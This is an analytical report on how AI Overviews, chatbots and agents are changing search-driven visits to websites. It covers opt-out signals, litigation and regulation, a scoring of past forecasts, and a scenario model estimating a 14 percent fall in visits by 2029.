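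### One signal for training

On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a shared way for sites to opt out of AI training. A site adds one instruction to its robots.txt file instead of naming every company's crawler, and it can make exceptions for particular pages. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will follow the instruction from February 1, 2027, and that Google plans to do so early that year. OpenAI promised to support it within months, and Anthropic has started work on it but has not given a date.

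The signal is convenient, but it will do little for visits. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes it as a voluntary measure about training that leaves the company's other crawler controls in place. A gardening site could therefore refuse training and still find its advice in an answer from ChatGPT's web search. Google will apply the signal more broadly and also keep the site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages. The site then faces the same problem as with any other opt-out, which is that Gemini can use a different gardening site.

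The signal may be more useful in licensing talks, because a publisher that wants to sell training rights needs a clear way to refuse free use.

### The courts and the European Union

American publishers have so far failed to stop AI Overviews with competition law. Judge Mehta dismissed Penske's case and antitrust claims by Chegg, an online study-help company, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. Penske's appeal could revive its case, but an appeal and a trial could easily take until 2029.

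Copyright law could apply to the answers themselves, but it protects the way an author expresses facts, not the facts, so anyone may report that moss grows in acidic soil without copying the paragraph that explains it. In November 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed news publishers to proceed with a claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere were similar enough to their articles to infringe copyright. The judge has not decided whether they did. If publishers win such cases, AI companies may write shorter and less similar summaries, which could still tell readers all they wanted to know.

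Agarwal and Sen think their experiment could matter in these cases, because courts deciding whether copying is fair often ask whether the new work replaces the original in the market. They don't claim it settles the legal question.

The European Commission is conducting an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI, including whether Google should compensate publishers and whether they can refuse without disappearing from search. Google doesn't bear the same loss, which supports the publishers' case. Xu and colleagues found that Google's advertisements still appear on pages with overviews, sometimes above the overview. But the investigation may not produce results soon, since the Commission took almost seven years to decide its case about Google's shopping results.

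In August 2026, the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must therefore assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to media pluralism, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. It doesn't have to pay the sites that ChatGPT draws on or send them any visitors. The data could still be useful, because outsiders know little about how often ChatGPT's users click through.

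Britain has gone further on ranking. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features. Sites can still all lose visits to an AI answer, because the rule only protects a site from unfair treatment compared with other sites.

### Who could gain by 2029?

Large news publishers have the best prospects because they can negotiate licenses and afford lawyers, and because AI companies need current reporting. By 2029, AI payments could plausibly supply a few percent of revenue at the best-known titles. That would keep some reporters employed but would not replace a business that depends on search traffic.

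Specialist sites could also do fairly well if they publish something nobody else has, such as laboratory tests of dishwashers. They can credibly threaten to opt out, and charging per use might work for them. Early payments for anime and gaming coverage support this, although the amounts may be small even there.

Sites that explain common facts have little to bargain with. The fifty moss guides are interchangeable, so an AI company needs only one of them to stay open and free. Payment can cover servers and staff at forums and other volunteer sites, but it can't bring back the people who stopped asking questions there.

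Compulsory payment is the remedy most likely to change the outlook for ordinary websites, though a law requiring it seems less likely than not to be in force across a large market by 2029. Google might withdraw AI Overviews to avoid paying, as it withdrew Google News from Spain, but this time websites would probably gain visits.

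## How accurate were earlier forecasts, and what should we expect by 2029?

Most earlier forecasts went wrong because they used one quantity to predict another, usually the number of questions people ask to predict visits to websites. By 2029, people will probably ask about 25 percent more questions than in 2026, while search engines and chatbots will probably send websites about 14 percent fewer visits. The change in visits could plausibly range from a 40 percent fall to a 10 percent rise.

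### Gartner's 25 percent

In February 2024, the research firm Gartner (2024) predicted that "traditional search engine volume will drop 25%" by 2026 as people turned to chatbots and other virtual agents. It gave no starting figure and did not define "traditional".

Gartner's forecast failed when measured by the number of Google searches. If Google searches grew 5 percent a year, there were about 10 percent more in 2026 than in 2024, so Gartner missed by about 35 percentage points. Similarweb's data show no collapse either. The number of people visiting search engines grew 2 percent in the year to May 2026, according to a summary by the marketing agency Salience, while the number visiting AI sites grew 57 percent.

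A more generous reading of Gartner's forecast would count only searches that return a page without an AI answer. AI Overviews were still an experiment in February 2024, but by July 2026 they appeared on 43 percent of Google searches by Similarweb's count and 48 percent by Semrush's (Search Engine Roundtable, *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing*, 2026). If total searches rose 10 percent and 43 percent of them now carry an overview, searches without one fell by 37 percent. But Gartner expected search engines to lose business to chatbots, and Google kept the searches that now carry an overview.

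Search Engine Journal noted at the time that Gartner's forecast assumed search engines would stay as they were, which was its main weakness. The article also argued that AI answers cost too much to replace ordinary results, an objection that looks much weaker now.

Some press coverage changed Gartner's forecast. MediaPost's *Traditional Search Forecast To Fall 25% By 2026* applied the 25 percent to "traffic to publisher sites" as well as to search volume, though Gartner's press release had not mentioned that traffic. The addition confused searches with visits, but it proved more accurate than the original forecast. Publishers tracked by Chartbeat lost slightly more than half of their Google visits between July 2024 and July 2026.

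### What publishers expected

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, surveys news executives every year. In *Trends and Predictions 2025* (Newman and Cherubini, 2025), 74 percent of 326 news leaders in 51 countries said they worried about losing search traffic. Their worry was justified, since Google Search page views across Chartbeat's network fell 34 percent that year, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it didn't include the size or date of the expected loss.

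In a later survey, publishers expected search traffic to fall by more than 40 percent within three years, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More AI Search Links, Still No Click Data For SEOs*. That period ends around the start of 2029. The forecast may prove too gloomy, because publishers answered just as search traffic was dropping fastest, and in North America search's share of page views has changed little since early 2026.

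Publishers distinguished questions from visits, but readers of the survey may mistake search visits for all visits. Total visits have fallen much less than search visits.

### When will AI send more visitors than search?

*We Studied the Impact of AI Search on SEO Traffic* (Handley, 2025), a Semrush study, predicted that AI search would send websites more visitors than traditional search by early 2028. The study covered about 500 topics in digital marketing and search optimization, whose readers probably adopt AI tools earlier than most people. Handley thought other industries would likely follow, and Semrush later repeated the date for websites in general.

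In June 2025, search engines sent 1,000 websites about 23 visits for every visit from AI platforms, according to Similarweb data reported by Digiday. For AI visits to match search visits by January 2028, the ratio of AI to search visits would have to grow about 3.4-fold each year. ChatGPT's referrals to publishers roughly tripled in 2025, so the forecast is conceivable, but few products keep up that pace for two and a half years.

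The forecast will also be hard to check. It includes people who read an AI answer and later type in the site's address, but the site's software records them as direct visitors. Handley says the switch could come much sooner if AI Mode becomes Google's default. In that case, visits from Google would be counted as visits from AI, without any site gaining a reader. Google said in May 2026 that it was merging AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single experience, according to TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026*.

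Handley also forecast that AI visitors would be worth as much in total as search visitors by the end of 2027, which is easier to meet than the first forecast. Semrush found that an AI visitor was 4.4 times as valuable as a search visitor, measured by how often visitors did what the site wanted, such as buying something. At that ratio, AI visits need to reach only 23 percent of search visits, which would take about a doubling each year. This could happen for companies that sell software. Sites that earn their money from advertising don't get this advantage, because they are paid for views.

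### Google's assurances

When Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, it claimed in *Generative AI in Search* that people with overviews used Search more, and that a link inside an overview got more clicks than the same page would have got as an ordinary listing. Liz Reid went further in an interview with The Verge, saying that early data pointed to more clicks to the open web (reproduced in 10minhotel's *Google is redesigning its search engine*).

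The claim that people search more fits Google's later query growth, although the field experiment couldn't confirm that overviews caused it. The claim about links could be true but misleading. Suppose a page ranked fifteenth used to get 1 click per 1,000 searches and gets 5 once an overview cites it. Its clicks have increased fivefold, but websites overall have lost about 250 of the 620 clicks they used to get from those 1,000 searches.

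Reid's prediction of more clicks was wrong for searches with an overview, where Agarwal and Sen found that clicks fell by about 40 percent. Total clicks are harder to judge because Google has never published them. Google has also lowered its claim. In August 2025, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025) reported a slight rise only in "quality clicks", after which people don't quickly return to Google. Reid argued that more queries and more links give websites more chances to be clicked, but this increases clicks only if people take those chances about as often as before.

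| Forecast | Outcome by late 2026 | What it mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner: search volume down 25% by 2026 | Wrong, volume rose | Questions asked of chatbots with questions lost by Google |
| MediaPost's version: publisher traffic down 25% too | Right direction, too mild | Questions with visits |
| Publishers: search traffic down over 40% in three years | Not due until 2029 | Nothing, but search visits are not all visits |
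| Semrush: more visits from AI than from search by early 2028 | Not due, looks unlikely | Visits from AI with visits AI may have influenced |
| Google: more searching and more clicks | Searching up, clicks per search down | Questions with visits |

### A model for 2029

The model below keeps these quantities apart. It adds up visits from two channels, search engines and chatbots:

visits = *Q* × [(1 − *m*) × *k* × (1 − *c* × *e*) + *m* × *r*]

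*Q* is the number of questions people ask, and *m* is the share they ask chatbots. A search with no AI answer brings *k* clicks to outside websites. AI answers appear on a share *c* of searches and remove a share *e* of the clicks those searches would otherwise bring. Each chatbot question brings *r* visits.

For 2026, *Q* is 100. Chatbots get 21 of those questions, based on the earlier middle estimate that they receive 3.8 billion of the 18.2 billion questions asked each day. The field experiment gives 0.62 clicks for *k* and 40 percent for *e*, and Similarweb gives 43 percent for *c*. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit, and a redesign in May 2026 multiplied ChatGPT's referrals by about 2.5. Assuming four or five questions per session, these two figures put *r* at roughly 0.03 now. With these values, 100 questions lead to about 41 visits, fewer than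 one of them from a chatbot.

Between 2024 and early 2026, unpaid clicks to websites outside Google fell from 360 to 232 per 1,000 US searches, or 36 percent, by SparkToro's count. The formula predicts a fall of 17 percent from overviews alone. Some of the gap comes from SparkToro's change of data supplier. But clicks per search were already falling before overviews existed, by about 4 percent a year between 2016 and 2024, so the forecast also lowers *k* over time. Even with that decline included, the formula predicts a fall of only 23 percent, which suggests that the middle forecast may overestimate clicks to websites.

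| Input | 2026 | 2029, bad for websites | 2029, middle | 2029, good for websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 100 | 113 | 124 | 145 |
| Share asked of chatbots | 21% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| Searches with an AI answer | 43% | 90% | 70% | 48% |
| Clicks lost per affected search | 40% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Visits per 100 chatbot questions | 3 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Clicks per 100 searches with no AI answer | 62 | 48 | 55 | 62 |

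The figures for questions reuse three estimates of growth from 2023 to 2026: the low total, the middle total after removing extra steps and duplicates, and the full middle total. Chatbots' share rose from about 1 percent to 21 percent in that period, and a similar rise in percentage points by 2029 would take it to about 40 percent. The middle value for chatbots' share is lower than that because Google's queries are still growing.

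The good value for AI coverage comes from Semrush's current count. The middle and bad values assume that Google keeps extending AI answers, but more slowly than in the past year. The bad value for clicks lost comes from Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026), which found that the loss for top-ranking pages had grown from 34.5 to 58 percent in eight months.

The good value, 30 percent, is a judgment based on two trends. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reports that click rates stopped falling in January and February 2026, although the agency had widened its sample to include less exposed kinds of search. Overviews are also spreading to searches where they do less harm. Semrush found that informational searches fell from 91 percent of searches with an overview in January 2025 to 57 percent by October.

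For chatbots, the bad value assumes the gains from the redesign disappear, and the good value assumes another equally effective redesign. The good value would also fit today's links if sessions average only 1.75 questions, as in Semrush's data. In the last row, clicks on plain results pages fall by 8 percent a year, by 4 percent a year, or not at all.

### What the model gives

With the middle values, websites get 14 percent fewer visits from search engines and chatbots in 2029 than in 2026. Google searches grow by about 10 percent, but each brings 23 percent fewer clicks. Chatbots answer 77 percent more questions but still supply only about 3 percent of the visits, so Semrush's date looks unlikely.

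The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Visits in 2029, bad value | Visits in 2029, good value |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks lost per affected search | −30% | −6% |
| Questions asked | −21% | +1% |
| Clicks per search with no AI answer | −24% | −3% |
| Searches with an AI answer | −23% | −4% |
| Share asked of chatbots | −25% | −8% |
| Visits per chatbot question | −16% | −9% |

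The number of clicks lost per affected search has the largest effect on the result, slightly larger than that of growth in questions. Fast growth in questions is the only single change that brings visits back to their 2026 level. The chatbots' referral rate matters least, because even 8 visits per 100 questions is far below Google's rate.

If every input took its bad value, visits would fall by 63 percent, and if every input took its good value, they would rise by 47 percent. The inputs are unlikely to all err in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the range is −39 to +10 percent, calculated by squaring each input's difference from the middle result, adding the squares and taking the square root. If each input has about a one in ten chance of being worse than its bad value, and the same chance of being better than its good value, the chance that visits fall at all is a little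 over three in four.

The errors aren't fully independent. If Google puts AI answers on nearly every search, many of those searches will be for a bank or a shop, so the average loss of clicks per search should shrink. The click data also come mostly from American desktop computers, and the loss could be larger on phones.

### What the trend lines miss

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as comparing hotels and booking one. An agent may open twenty pages, extract the prices and cancellation rules, and fill in a form, while the user sees only the confirmation. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes how this breaks the usual way of paying for content, since nobody sees the advertisements. For example, a travel blog earns nothing when an agent reads its recommendation and books the hotel.

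Agents can also inflate traffic figures. An agent may load twenty pages where a person used to load five, and a publisher who can't tell agents from people would see growth. If agents took over one in ten of the human visits left in the middle scenario, human visits would be down 22 percent instead of 14.

Ads in chatbot answers will bring some visits to websites, mostly those of advertisers. People click on ChatGPT's ads 0.68 percent of the time on average, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026). Even if every chatbot question in the middle scenario carried an ad, those clicks would equal less than 1 percent of the visits websites get today. Ads could matter more by changing what chatbot companies choose to show, because a company that sells clicks has less reason to include unpaid links.

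A redesign can quickly change how many visitors an AI assistant refers to other websites. On May 7, 2026, ChatGPT began showing more prominent links to brands, and its referrals rose by about 150 percent within a week, according to Similarweb data reported by Search Engine Roundtable. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* found that the increase lasted throughout the period it measured.

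Most of the new visits went to companies' homepages, whose share of referrals rose from about 25 to nearly 60 percent, according to Salience. If ChatGPT used to send 100 visits, 25 of them to homepages, it would now send 250, 150 of them to homepages. Homepage visits would have grown sixfold, but visits to articles, guides and other inner pages would have grown by only a third, from 75 to 100. A similar change at Google would have a much larger effect, because Google sends many more visitors.

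Late adopters could make the next few years look better than they are. The audience for AI search is getting older, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Agarwal and Sen found some evidence that overviews reduce clicks more among older people. New chatbot users tend to keep googling at first.

Semrush found that people who started using ChatGPT in early 2025 went from 10.5 to 12.6 Google sessions a week, as described in MBI Deep Dives' *Beyond the "Search" Box*. But the study covered only the first 90 days after adoption, too short to catch the later declines seen in the Comscore studies. A second Semrush study followed an earlier group for 500 days and found no decline, so late adopters may not cut back either. Researchers should follow new users for at least six months before calling the result expansion.

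### Five kinds of site

Different kinds of site vary widely around the average. These figures are judgments, made by adjusting the middle scenario for what is known about each kind of site. They cover only visits from search engines and chatbots.

| Kind of site | Expected change, 2026 to 2029 | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| News | −30% | −50% to −5% |
| Reference | −35% | −55% to −15% |
| Discussion | −10% | −35% to +15% |
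| Shopping | −5% | −20% to +10% |
| Software makers and online tools | No change | −25% to +25% |

News sites have been losing visits about twice as fast as overviews alone would explain, so the average is too optimistic for them. Their total traffic should fall much less, because search now supplies only 12 percent of page views at Chartbeat's North American publishers. Losing 30 percent of that would reduce their page views by less than 4 percent. In Abu-Fadel's report, Ezra Eeman of the news publishers' association WAN-IFRA suggests that small outlets may hold up better if they have local information that few others publish.

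In early 2026, overviews appeared on 53 percent of informational searches. If that rises to 90 percent by 2029, and each overview takes half the clicks instead of 40 percent, the formula gives a fall of about a third in visits to reference sites. Chatbots won't make up the difference. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT sessions surrounded by visits to reference sites were among the least likely to lead to a click.

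Discussion sites are the hardest to forecast. Google's AI answers now quote forums and link to the threads, which could bring in readers or make a visit unnecessary. The sources that AI systems cite most also change. Eeman notes that Wikipedia was once cited most, followed by Reddit and YouTube, so a forum that does well in 2027 could drop out of the answers a year later.

Shops still have to take the order, and AI overviews have been rare on product searches, appearing on roughly 4 percent in the data that Search Engine Journal cites. A larger share of shops' visits will probably come from paid ads. Search consultant Aleyda Solis compared clicks in several US markets between January 2025 and January 2026 and found the biggest shifts in text and product ads. The outlook for review sites should be closer to the forecast for reference sites.

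Software makers and tool sites benefit most from chatbots' links. In Shi and colleagues' data, 13.6 percent of ChatGPT sessions that took place amid visits to programming sites led to a visit, the highest rate of any category. Agents tend to reduce visits, because a programmer's AI assistant can read the manual without the programmer opening it. Question sites such as Stack Overflow, however, have little activity left to lose.

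### What to watch

Several of the inputs will get new readings well before 2029. The table gives the values that should change the forecast.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Raise the forecast if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid outside clicks per 1,000 US searches (SparkToro) | 232 in early 2026 | Above 220 in early 2028 | Below 170 in early 2028 |
| Clicks lost per affected search, in a new randomized experiment | 40% | Below 30% | Above 60% |
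| Searches with an AI answer (Similarweb) | 43% in mid-2026 | Below 50% in mid-2028 | Above 80%, unless most of the growth is in brand searches |
| Visits per 100 ChatGPT messages | About 3 (rough estimate) | Above 8 | Below 1.5 |
| Google's yearly query growth | Fastest in five years, no figure given | Above 8% for two years | Any yearly fall |
| Google referrals to Chartbeat's publishers | Down 40% in a year | Down less than 5% a year | Down more than 25% again |

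The middle scenario implies about 195 outside clicks per 1,000 searches in early 2028, so SparkToro's next studies will be an early test of it. They need to use the same panel as in 2026, or the comparison will have the same weakness as the last one.

Google could provide a better measure, but in spring 2026 its reports to website owners still did not separate clicks in AI features from other clicks, according to Search Engine Journal. Britain's competition regulator now requires Google to give publishers those figures. If the figures show that people click through from AI answers nearly as often as from ordinary results, the estimate of clicks lost is too high and the forecast should rise.

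For agents, the number to watch is the share of retailers' orders placed without a person opening the retailer's site, but nobody publishes a reliable count yet. If large retailers report a share above about 10 percent, forecasts of human visits should come down, even if sales are growing.

New writing should be measured separately from visits, because on Wikipedia it has held up while visits fell. The indicators to follow are Wikipedia's edits and new accounts, the number of people commenting on Reddit, and the number of reporters news publishers employ. If Wikipedia's edits start to fall after years of growth, its remaining volunteers are no longer making up for the missing newcomers.
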